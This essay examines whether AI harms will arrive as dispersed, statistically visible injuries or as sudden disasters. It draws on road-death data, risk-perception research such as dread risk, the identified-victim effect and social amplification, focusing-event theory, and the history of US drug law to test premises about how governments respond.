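# Will AI harm come as tolerated statistics or as sudden disasters?

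## Two patterns of harm and the argument about AI

Some of the harm that technologies cause comes in single events that everybody hears about, like an explosion or a crash. The rest builds up from small or separate injuries whose total size nobody sees until someone adds them together. A common claim is that governments respond to the first kind much faster than the second. If this is true, it matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because legislatures are now deciding which AI harms companies must report and whether safety rules should come before or after something goes badly wrong.

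The United States had an example of each pattern in January 2025. On the evening of January 29, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. It was the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001. Within a year the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). In the same month about 2,690 people died on American roads, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). That is about 607 deaths a week, or 87 a day, so an average day of driving killed more people than the collision did.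 The rate has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) estimates 7,770 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, or about 604 a week.

### Five properties that usually travel together

A **sudden disaster** is a single event that does great harm in a short time and a small area, and that everyone learns of at once. **Dispersed harm** is spread over many people, places and years, so its size can't be seen from any single event. These definitions are based on five properties, and the two sets of January deaths differ in all five.

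The obvious differences are in how concentrated the deaths were in time and place. The collision happened in a moment, half a mile from an airport, while the road deaths were spread across the month and the country. Another difference is whether the public knows who the victims are. Road victims are known to their families, but the public mostly hears of them as a total. The collision was also easier to trace to specific causes, which investigators could identify as a helicopter route that ran beneath a landing path and radio calls that never fully got through. Police can often explain a single car crash too, but it's much harder to say how many of the 2,690 road deaths were due to causes such as speed limits or the design of junctions.

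The last property is novelty, meaning how far a harm stands out from what people already expect. The United States had not had an air disaster on that scale for 23 years. Road deaths in January 2025 were 1.4 percent lower than in January 2024, so they did not stand out.

The five need not occur together. Suppose a smelter leaks lead into one town's wells for thirty years, and blood tests eventually show which residents carry it. That harm is slow, but it has one place, one source and identifiable victims. Or suppose a bank's faulty software update takes three dollars from each of a million customers at noon, and engineers find the faulty line of code that afternoon. The losses total three million dollars, but each customer has lost too little to sue over.

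| Property | Sudden disaster | Dispersed harm | Leaking smelter | Bank software fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated in time | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Concentrated in place | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Victims identified | Yes | No | Yes, after blood tests | Only as entries in a ledger |
| Easy to attribute | Yes | No | Yes, once someone tests the water | Yes |
| Novel against the baseline | Yes | No | Only on discovery | Yes |

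Mixed cases like these help separate the possible explanations. If governments impose strict new rules in towns with leaking smelters soon after the blood tests, then speed of onset can't be what prompts them to act, and identified victims or a clear culprit become more likely explanations.

A harm can also change pattern partway through. Swedish Defence University (2021) describes Covid-19 in Sweden as a slow crisis that became acute in March 2020. It says the authorities had ranked pandemics among the gravest threats for years and knew the virus was spreading abroad, but were slow to act until then. Even the Potomac collision, though sudden, had a cause that went back years. The NTSB found that existing safety data showed repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not analysed the data properly or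 acted in time.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) sets out to define the "creeping crisis", a related concept in crisis research. In the wording used by EUSBSR, the European Union's strategy for the Baltic Sea region, a creeping crisis is a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that evolves over time and space, shows itself in precursor events, draws uneven attention and gets an insufficient response. Including the insufficient response makes the term awkward for testing how governments behave, because every creeping crisis has then met a weak response by definition. A definition of dispersed harm therefore has to rest only on how the harm is distributed.

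### Counting people nobody can name

When US unemployment offices began using ID.me, a service that checks identity by matching faces, the software failed to recognise a man named Bill Baine, and he went months without benefits. His daughter drove in from out of town to help, but the problem ended only after a journalist suggested that he try the internet connection at a public library in another town. Thomas and Bartolo (2022) tell his story in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* and report that the number of people receiving unemployment benefits fell by 40 percent in the three weeks after ID.me was introduced. Officials presumed that some of the missing recipients were fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were people like Baine.

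Baine is an **identified victim**, a specific person whom the system is known to have harmed. The others who wrongly lost their money are **statistical victims**, people whose harm is known only through a change in a total or a rate, in this case a 40 percent fall. They are just as real as he is, but a reporter can't tell from that figure whom to interview.

Statistical victims who die are usually counted as **excess deaths**, the deaths above the number expected without the cause. If a city expects 200 deaths in a July week and records 290 during a heat wave, it has 90 excess deaths, even if no death certificate mentions heat.

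But a small rise in deaths can continue for months before this method can detect it. Suppose a pollutant adds 10 deaths to the city's usual 200 each week. If deaths vary only by chance, a weekly count of 200 has a standard deviation (the typical size of its random swings) of about 14, the square root of 200, so the extra 10 can't be distinguished from chance. Over a full year, the city expects 10,400 deaths with a standard deviation of about 102. The extra 520 deaths are roughly five times that, which is large enough to detect. Real death counts vary more than this because of flu and weather, so detecting the increase takes longer or requires a larger population.

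**Attribution** means establishing that a given cause produced a given harm. It is sometimes possible to attribute a share of a group's harm to a cause without being able to attribute any one person's harm to it. Thomas and Bartolo give the example of a chemical plant that releases waste into the air once a week. Some neighbours develop asthma, which also has genetic and other environmental causes. If asthma cases nearby double and nothing else has changed, the plant probably caused about half of them. But no doctor can say which half, and a court hearing one patient's claim will want to know whether the plant caused that patient's asthma.

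With AI the trouble can start earlier, since people may not learn that a system made a decision about them. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, calls this the "knowledge gap problem". She also describes a "threshold problem", in which a person knows about the harm but finds it too small to be worth challenging, as the bank's customers did.

The last concept is the **denominator**, the amount of use or exposure that we divide harms by to get a rate. Without it, a count of harms can hide how much the risk has changed. By NHTSA's figures, US road deaths rose about 7 percent from 2019 to 2020, from 36,355 to 39,007. But Americans drove much less in 2020, so deaths per 100 million vehicle miles rose about 21 percent, from 1.11 to 1.34.

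For chatbots the correction seems to run the other way. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support over either. The AI Incident Database, a public archive built mostly from news stories, held two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose only about 1.7 times, from 2.4 million to 4 million. All such conversations, harmful or not, tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from about 60 percent to about 33 percent.

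These are rough estimates, extrapolated to all other chatbots from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainties, the interpretation that use rose while harm per use fell received only 59 percent of the weight. Still, the example shows why a headline count isn't enough on its own. Judging whether chatbots are getting safer requires the rate of harm per use, though the count of 4 million is the more useful figure for planning a crisis service.

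### The argument, and what would break it

The argument about AI has three premises and two conclusions.

1. **Premise 1.** Most AI harm will be dispersed.
2. **Premise 2.** Societies regulate dispersed harm late and weakly.
3. **Premise 3.** Societies answer disasters quickly and strongly.
4. **First conclusion.** If rules wait for public alarm, most AI harm will go unregulated.
5. **Second conclusion.** Reporting built around single incidents will miss most AI harm.

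Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made an early case for something like premise 1 in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They objected to sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse, because AI can also do damage by changing the conditions in which people compete. For example, it can displace workers and erode privacy without malfunctioning or being misused. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, borrows the phrase "slow violence" from writing on environmental justice to describe similarly gradual damage. But harm with a structural cause can also be sudden. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of AI that makes a country's nuclear forces easier to find and destroy, which would push states toward escalating first in a crisis, raising the risk of nuclear war.

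Premise 1 would be false if one AI disaster, or a handful, did more damage than everything else combined. Counting incidents can't settle this, because one catastrophe could do more damage than ten thousand small incidents combined. The total also depends on which harms are included. Smuha distinguishes harm to individuals, harm to groups, and harm to interests shared by a whole society, such as equal treatment or fair elections. A biased face recognition system can cause all three, but the third has no victims to count and no agreed unit of measurement. Leaving it out probably makes the dispersed share of harm look smaller than it is.

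Testing premise 2 requires definitions of "late" and "weakly". "Late" could mean late after the harm began or late after good evidence appeared, and those dates may be decades apart. "Weakly" has to mean weakly for the amount of harm, compared with how governments respond to other problems. The premise would be false if governments had often regulated dispersed harms strictly soon after the evidence appeared. It would also be misleading if the rules came late for a reason unrelated to the harm being dispersed, such as the expense of fixing the problem, or if governments seemed to tolerate harms they didn't know about. European environmental law may offer counterexamples, since it deals with dispersed harm. As Smuha describes it, regulators require impact assessments in advance, and members of the public can challenge some decisions without showing that they were personally harmed.

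Premise 3 would fail if the record showed that disasters changed little, or that the laws passed after them were mostly narrow or unenforced. Political scientists call an event that seizes the attention of the public and policymakers together a focusing event, but that attention doesn't guarantee new law. The 50 recommendations made after the Potomac collision went mainly to the FAA and the Army. The NTSB's chairwoman promised to "vigorously advocate" for them, which suggests that adoption was not automatic.

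Even if all three premises are true, the first conclusion is slightly too strong. Under premise 2, dispersed harm is regulated late and weakly, which is better than "unregulated". The conclusion also holds only if laws passed in alarm after a disaster stay close to the events that prompted them. Such a law could reach well beyond the disaster, for instance by forcing companies to test every product before release, and would then catch some dispersed harm. The argument is really about damage that breaks no existing rule. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* makes this point about the EU, whose AI rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm and so leave out the cumulative effects of lawful systems.

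The second conclusion rests on premise 1 and on how reporting systems work, and doesn't need premises 2 and 3. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points to California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, which sets thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, and has no provision for adding incidents together. The paper contrasts this with the wave of non-consensual sexual images that users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, while millions of them rate 4 or 5 only if someone assesses them together. A chatbot's effect on its users' mental health may have no starting date and no event to report, which Gomez and colleagues call a "standing condition".

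*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its method favours acute and alarming events, and that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce anything to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports incident reporting as a complement to large-scale studies rather than a substitute for them.

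The second conclusion would be false if combining small reports were enough to reveal the large pattern. Sometimes it is, and EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to group computer failures that share a root cause. But someone has to combine the reports, and an agency can have the data without doing so, as the FAA did with close encounters over the Potomac.

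## Why a hundred deaths at once weigh more than a hundred spread over years

Premises 2 and 3 describe governments, but the usual explanation for them starts with how individuals judge danger. Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why a hundred deaths in one afternoon disturb people more than a hundred deaths over ten years. Some have much better evidence than others. The best-known one has done badly in recent replications, and another, taken by itself, predicts the opposite of what it is supposed to explain.

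### Dread, unfamiliarity and memory

The psychologist Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised early studies in which he and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on scales such as voluntary or involuntary, controllable or uncontrollable, and old or new. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis to reduce them to two main dimensions. Dread was high for hazards that people saw as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they threatened. Unfamiliarity was high for hazards that seemed new, invisible, poorly understood or slow to take effect. Nuclear power scored high on both. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk followed expected deaths per year much more closely.

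Researchers now mostly use **dread risk** to mean a rare event that could kill many people at once, such as an air crash or a reactor accident. Slovic's ratings fit the idea that people fear such events more than everyday causes of death, but they don't show that the number of simultaneous deaths is the reason. Driving also differs from nuclear power in that drivers choose to drive, feel in control and know the hazard well. Delay doesn't seem to reassure people either. *The Psychology of Risk* (Slovic, 2009) lists delayed harm among the features that make a risk less acceptable, along with newness and lack of control. People may therefore be alarmed by a slow poison from a new chemical but not by a steady toll of deaths from a familiar machine.

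People also misjudge how often things happen. Few know the mortality tables, so they tend to go by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call availability. News media give rare and dramatic risks more than their share of coverage. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) cites research in which people's estimates of the main causes of death were related to how much coverage each cause received.

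Regression to the mean may explain part of this pattern. Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) note in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* that it accounts for some of people's general tendency to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. Someone who has no idea of the figures will guess somewhere in the middle for every cause of death, which is too high for botulism and too low for heart disease, even if news coverage has not influenced them.

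### Identified victims and the failed replications

In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that strangers will send money to a small girl who needs a costly operation to stay alive until Christmas. But hardly anyone will donate when they hear that, without a new tax, hospitals will get slightly worse and a few more patients will die. The stronger response to a known person is called the **identified-victim effect**.

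It is hard to test whether identifying a victim in itself makes people give more, because a name and a photograph also give donors information, and they may be responding to that. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by revealing nothing about the victim. In one experiment, they asked people to help a charity build a house for a needy family. They told some people that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would select one later. People gave more when the charity had already made its choice.

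Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, then tried to teach people to overcome the effect. They paid people at a Pennsylvania university $5 to fill in an unrelated survey and let them donate any of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and saw her picture. Others read statistics about millions of hungry people in several African countries. In an experiment with 159 people, those who read about Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations.

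In another of their experiments, with 121 people, those who had not been taught about the effect gave $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 to the statistical victims. Those who had first read a short lesson about it gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson nearly closed the gap by making people less generous to Rokia.

These results have not held up well. Maier and colleagues (2024) repeated the study and found no effect. They estimated that identifying the victim explained none of the variation in giving, with a margin of error that allowed for 0.3 percent at most, according to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The psychologist Gilad Feldman, who worked on that replication, lists 15 mostly weak, mixed or null results in a signed peer review, all but two of them from 2021 or later. He says that such failures to replicate changed his view of the field.

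A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley pooled 41 effects from 22 experiments and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification explained a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. When Maier and colleagues corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

The effect still seems to occur in real cases. Americans sent more than $700,000 for "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987, and a $5 choice on a form isn't much like watching a rescue on television. One of the newer studies on Feldman's list also found that adding a photograph raised donations. But the claim that governments neglect dispersed harm because its victims aren't identifiable can no longer rest on the donation experiments, and would need evidence from actual laws.

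### Does the number of deaths explain the reaction?

Ten more deaths seem to matter a great deal when they raise a toll from zero to ten, but hardly at all when they raise it from 2,680 to 2,690. Slovic calls this declining sensitivity psychophysical numbing. He also suggests that compassion may collapse altogether for very large losses, because people's capacity to feel is limited and they don't act on what they can't feel.

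Suppose society gives a weight of N^α to an accident that kills N people. If α is 1, every death counts the same, and one accident with 100 deaths weighs as much as 100 accidents with one death each. If α is 2, the single accident weighs 10,000 and the 100 separate ones weigh 100 in total. Numbing means α is below 1. If α is 0.5, the single accident weighs only 10, a tenth of the total for the separate accidents.

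So numbing on its own should make people care *less* about disasters. It can help explain the neglect of dispersed harm only if people hear about the deaths as one big total instead of one at a time. The public hears about road deaths in roughly that way, as a total.

People also respond to proportions more than to counts. In an example from Small and colleagues, ten deaths cause great concern in a community of 200 but seem negligible among many millions. The Potomac collision killed everyone aboard, while road crashes that month killed fewer than one American in 100,000. The newer evidence is mixed here too. Feldman lists one study in which three adults drew more help than one, and another in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one.

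Other analysts had proposed versions of the formula as a guide to policy, and a common view was that α should be above 1, because one large accident is worse than many small ones. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), by Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, drew on several empirical studies to argue that no function of N was good enough to guide policy. An accident's effect on society depends heavily on its **signal value**, meaning how far people take the accident as a sign that worse ones may follow.

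Kasperson and colleagues write that the radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, yet the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and more public opposition to nuclear power. If no one dies, N^α is zero for every positive α, so the formula can't account for that reaction. A train wreck, by contrast, may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people think they understand trains.

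Reacting more strongly to a sudden disaster can be reasonable, because the disaster may show that the risk is higher than people thought. Suppose engineers say that a new kind of plant will have a serious accident once in 1,000 years. A resident is 95 percent sure that they are right, but allows a 5 percent chance that the true rate is once in 10 years. Then an accident happens in the first year. This was 100 times more likely at the higher rate, so by Bayes' rule the 5 percent should rise to about 84 percent, and the resident should now expect about fourteen times as many accidents per year as before. In a country that has tens of thousands of fatal car crashes a year, one more barely changes anyone's estimate of the risk of driving.

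Events other than disasters may also have high signal value. Kasperson and colleagues' examples include a report that chlorofluorocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals, were depleting the ozone layer, and regulators resigning on grounds of conscience. Dispersed harm can therefore cause sudden alarm if someone discovers it suddenly.

### How alarm spreads

An accident's signal value also depends on who passes the news along. Kasperson and colleagues call this process the **social amplification of risk**. Information about a hazard goes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, agencies, reporters, activist groups and friends. Each drops some of it, strengthens or weakens the rest and attaches values to it. People then act on what they have heard, and their actions have wider effects. When bacteria turned up in one prestigious Swiss cheese, the Swiss authorities ordered 200 tons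 of it burned. Rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, then fell by more than 25 percent.

The same process can also reduce public concern about a risk. Indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt are all dispersed harms, and Kasperson and colleagues say that this process kept public interest in them low although the dangers were well documented.

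The framework's weakness is that it can describe almost any outcome afterwards, and its creators called it "fledgling" and not yet a full theory. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested one part of it by passing messages along chains of eight people. Seven chains dealt with nuclear energy, a high-dread topic, and seven with food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that gave a balanced account, then wrote a message for the next person, who wrote one for the next. Of the statements about nuclear energy, 74 percent were negative, against 65 percent for additives, and only the nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain. Showing some of the sixth participants the original articles did not bring the nuclear messages back to their starting point.

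That is decent evidence that talk alone can skew a balanced account, but weaker evidence about dread. With only one topic of each kind, something else about nuclear energy could explain the difference. Participants' own sense of risk also rose about as much for additives as for nuclear energy.

### Road deaths after September 11, 2001

Fear of a dread risk can itself kill people. After terrorists crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, Americans flew less, and passenger miles in October were 20 percent lower than a year before. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer suspected that some people who avoided planes had died in cars instead. His first analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, covered only the last three months of 2001. It put the extra road deaths at 353, more than the 266 deaths aboard the four planes, as Science News reported in *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*.

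Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, extended the count to a full year. His baseline was the average number of fatal crashes for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000, plus nine a month because 2001 had been running slightly higher even before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that comes to about 1,595 deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four flights. Driving also rose during those twelve months, most of all on rural interstates, and then both driving and crashes returned to normal.

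The timing fits well, but the estimate attributes every extra death to people avoiding planes, and Gigerenzer's own mileage figures suggest that this is too many. Americans drove about 3 percent more than a year earlier. Normal growth was about 0.9 percent, so the unusual increase was roughly 2 percent. There were about 4 percent more crashes than usual. If crashes rise in line with miles, the additional driving explains only about half of the extra crashes. The rest might have come from riskier driving, perhaps by people who weren't used to long trips, or from something unrelated to the attacks. Gigerenzer says that a non-experimental study can't rule out every alternative. However, the increase in deaths varied widely between regions, and differences in how much driving had increased best explained that variation, which supports his account.

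Attacks in Europe had different results. In March 2004 bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but they didn't drive more, and fatal highway accidents fell. Gigerenzer suggests this may be because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and decades of experience with terrorism. After the bombings on London's public transport in July 2005, Ayton, Murray and Hampton, in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, found that people used the Underground less and cycled more. There were 214 additional cyclist casualties over six months, a 15.4 percent increase, but no detectable rise in car accidents. People in all three countries avoided the form of transport that had been attacked, but the harm this did depended on what they used instead.

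### Is the stronger reaction a mistake?

Americans who drove to avoid dying in a plane were probably making a mistake by their own standards. Gigerenzer cites a calculation that a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carried about the same risk of death as 12 miles of driving. A society that fears disasters more than dispersed deaths is less obviously mistaken, and Bodemer and colleagues argue that this greater fear is not a mistake.

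Their simplest example is a population of 40, with ten children, ten young adults, ten older adults and ten elderly people. At each step the elderly die, everyone else moves up one group, and each young adult has exactly one child. If nothing goes wrong, the population stays at 40. Suppose a disaster kills five young adults at step 1. The population falls to 35, then to 30 at the next step because the five dead adults had no children, and stays there. If a disease instead kills one young adult at each of the first five steps, the population also falls to 30, but more slowly.

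| Step | Population after five deaths at once | Population with one death per step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 39 | 4 |
| 2 | 30 | 37 | 7 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| 4 | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| 5 | 30 | 31 | 1 |
| 6 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The differences add up to 20 "people-years", where each person alive at a given step counts as one. Each hazard killed five young adults, but the population lost more people-years to the disaster. Bodemer and colleagues conclude that fearing the disaster more is not an irrational bias.

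The arithmetic is right, but the gap comes from when the deaths happen, not from how concentrated they are. The disaster strikes at step 1, while the disease deaths come at step 3 on average. If the disaster also struck at step 3, the population would run 40, 40, 35, 30, 30, 30, which adds up to 205, the same total as for the disease. If it struck at step 5, the disaster would take away 20 fewer people-years than the disease. Bodemer and colleagues also ran larger simulations, including one based on the US population in 2010, but in all of them the two hazards begin at the same moment, so the disaster's deaths always come earlier on average.

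The example's result also depends on nobody having an extra child to make up for the ones who were never born. It depends on the victims being the same age in both cases, too. When Bodemer and colleagues simulated 160 people, the gap was smaller for deaths among older groups and sometimes reversed. Finally, the example assumes that the disease stops once it has killed as many people as the disaster, but real dispersed harms such as road deaths seldom stop at that point.

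Most importantly, the model measures harm by population size. Bodemer and colleagues accordingly suggest that governments respond to dread risks by encouraging births or immigration. That might restore the population, but it would do nothing for the people who died. Their deaths are equally bad for them whether they die together or separately, and nothing in the model shows otherwise.

People's fear also probably doesn't track losses to the population. Bodemer and colleagues cite a finding by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero that fear peaks for risks that kill around 100 people and doesn't increase for larger tolls. This fits the idea that humans evolved to fear losing their whole group, since for most of human history people lived in groups that rarely exceeded 100. But a disaster that kills 10,000 people damages a population far more than one that kills 100, so if fear tracked the damage, it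 would keep rising with the toll.

An accident's signal value is a better defence of the stronger reaction. When an accident happens in a poorly understood system, it makes sense to investigate at once and look for the same fault elsewhere, even if few people died. But this is a reason to learn from the accident, and it doesn't make a life lost on a plane worth more than one lost on a road. This reason also gets weaker as the causes become clear.

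Another defence is that people may reasonably object more to a risk imposed on them than to one they choose. Kasperson and colleagues count some concerns of this kind as legitimate, and fault technical risk estimates for leaving them out. But these concerns also apply to much dispersed harm. People who live beside a busy road, for example, didn't choose the exhaust they breathe.

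## When a disaster leads to new law and when it does not

Public alarm leads to new law only if someone writes a bill and enough legislators vote for it before their attention moves elsewhere. Political scientists have studied this process since the 1980s. Their evidence supports premise 3, that societies respond to disasters quickly and strongly, in some famous cases but not for disasters in general.

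### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term **focusing event** in 1984. He used it loosely, so Thomas Birkland wrote a stricter definition in 1997, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote in full. An event has to meet these conditions:

- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- People can reasonably see it as harmful, or as a sign of harm to come. An accident that hurts nobody can therefore qualify.
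- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or "community of interest", such as the people who take a certain drug.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time, so officials have no chance to deal with it quietly first.

Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get. His conditions are close to those for a sudden disaster but don't require great harm.

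### From event to law

*Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains Kingdon's view that three processes run largely independently. Problems compete for policymakers' attention. Experts, officials and lobbyists work on solutions, often with no particular crisis in mind. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what is politically possible. A **policy window** is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs, who may have promoted the same solution for years, can then present it as the answer to that problem.

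A disaster can fail to produce a law at any of several steps, and many fail at the first because they get little attention. In a study described in UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, Amber Boydstun and her colleagues compared pairs of similar events, only one of which led to at least a week of very heavy news coverage. To get that coverage, an event had to be dramatic, connect with current debates or recent stories, and come when the news had room for it.

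If the event gets attention, groups compete to explain it. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, people variously blamed an act of God, a drunk captain and government interference. The choice of explanation matters because laws can't prevent an act of God, while blaming a drunk captain suggests stricter rules for crews. Opponents of new rules also organise. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues note that school shootings in the United States get a lot of attention but don't often change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

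Next, somebody needs a workable proposal. Writing one usually takes longer than attention to the disaster lasts, so it helps a great deal to have one ready. The Commons Library's summary of Kingdon's work lists several ways the window for policy change can close: the crisis passes, the problem seems to be fixed, key people leave, or no single proposal emerges.

Finally, legislators have to pass the proposal and pay for it, and the disaster itself can make that harder. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) models a government deciding how much to spend on limiting climate change. A climate disaster makes the spending look more worthwhile, but it also destroys output and forces the government to pay for rebuilding. The disaster can speed up climate policy or slow it down, depending on which effect is larger. The model is theoretical, so it shows how a disaster could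 delay policy but not how often that happens.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The Exxon Valdez spill was one of the clearest cases of a disaster leading to new law. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years, but public anger at the visible damage ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

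Earthquakes also led to many laws, particularly in California. The lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (Birkland, 2005) matches laws to the earthquakes that Birkland thought had prompted them. The Long Beach earthquake of 1933 led that year to the Field Act, which required safer school buildings. The San Fernando earthquake of 1971 led to a law on mapping faults in 1972, one on hospital safety in 1973, and a state commission on earthquake safety in 1975. California even passed two laws in 1986 after the 1985 Mexico City earthquake.

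Hurricanes had much less effect on state policy. Birkland found only one, Hurricane Andrew in 1992, that changed it as much as these earthquakes had. Andrew exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of building codes in Florida. The state then revised the codes, created a fund for catastrophic insurance losses and later spent $10 million a year on reducing storm damage.

Birkland suggested several reasons for the difference between earthquakes and hurricanes. Earthquake scientists and engineers had formed a large professional community that kept asking for a national programme, and they got one in 1977. The equivalent for windstorms came only in 2004. Nobody can forecast an earthquake, so people dread it more than a hurricane, which they can prepare for or flee. Large earthquakes also kept striking the same state. Engineers can strengthen buildings against earthquakes, but reducing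 hurricane damage often means restricting where people build, which is unpopular.

Testimony before Congress fits the first of these reasons. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not a particular storm had prompted the hearing. Earthquake witnesses talked about relief after a particular earthquake, but at other times they talked about the national programme to reduce earthquake danger. So earthquake experts were promoting a solution even when there was no recent disaster to exploit.

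It's hard to tell how much each reason matters, since earthquakes differ from hurricanes in all of these ways at once. Some links between earthquakes and laws are also weak. Birkland connects the 1977 national law to several earthquakes, including one in Alaska thirteen years earlier. California has so many earthquakes that almost any safety law there will follow one within a few years, whether or not the earthquake caused it.

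### Does the response follow the harm?

Some of the best-known disasters led to stronger or weaker laws than their number of victims would suggest.

| Event | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | US drug safety law in June 1938 |
| Thalidomide, late 1950s to 1962 | Over 10,000 birth defects worldwide, 17 in the official US count | Stricter US drug law in October 1962 |
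| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths | New US rules on operator training and emergency planning |
| Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | No identified victims | Binding treaty in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 116,000 people evacuated at first, fallout across Europe | Two conventions within five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Same severity rating as Chernobyl | Non-binding international action plan |
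| Covid-19, from 2019 | Over 2.3 million deaths by early 2021 | Eleven US laws by August 2020, none to prevent another pandemic |

### Two drug laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law didn't require. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the mixture killed more than 100 people in 15 states during September and October, many of them children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage* (1995) puts the number at 105. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made.

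The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had no power to seize a drug for being poisonous. It could act only because the label was false, since "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it didn't. A bill to replace the old law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's history. President Franklin Roosevelt signed it on June 25, 1938, eight months after the first deaths according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

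The disaster sped up the bill and led Congress to add a section on the safety of new drugs. But other dangerous drugs had been on sale while the bill was stuck. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol was still killing and blinding people years after it went on the market, and that cinchophen, a painkiller, had caused fatal liver damage. These slower harms had not got the bill passed, even though Congress had the same bill to consider and the same regulator asking for it.

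This is unusually good evidence that Congress responds more to a sudden disaster than to dispersed harm. But suddenness may not have been the reason, because the elixir also came from a single manufacturer, the cause of the deaths was obvious, and many of the victims were children.

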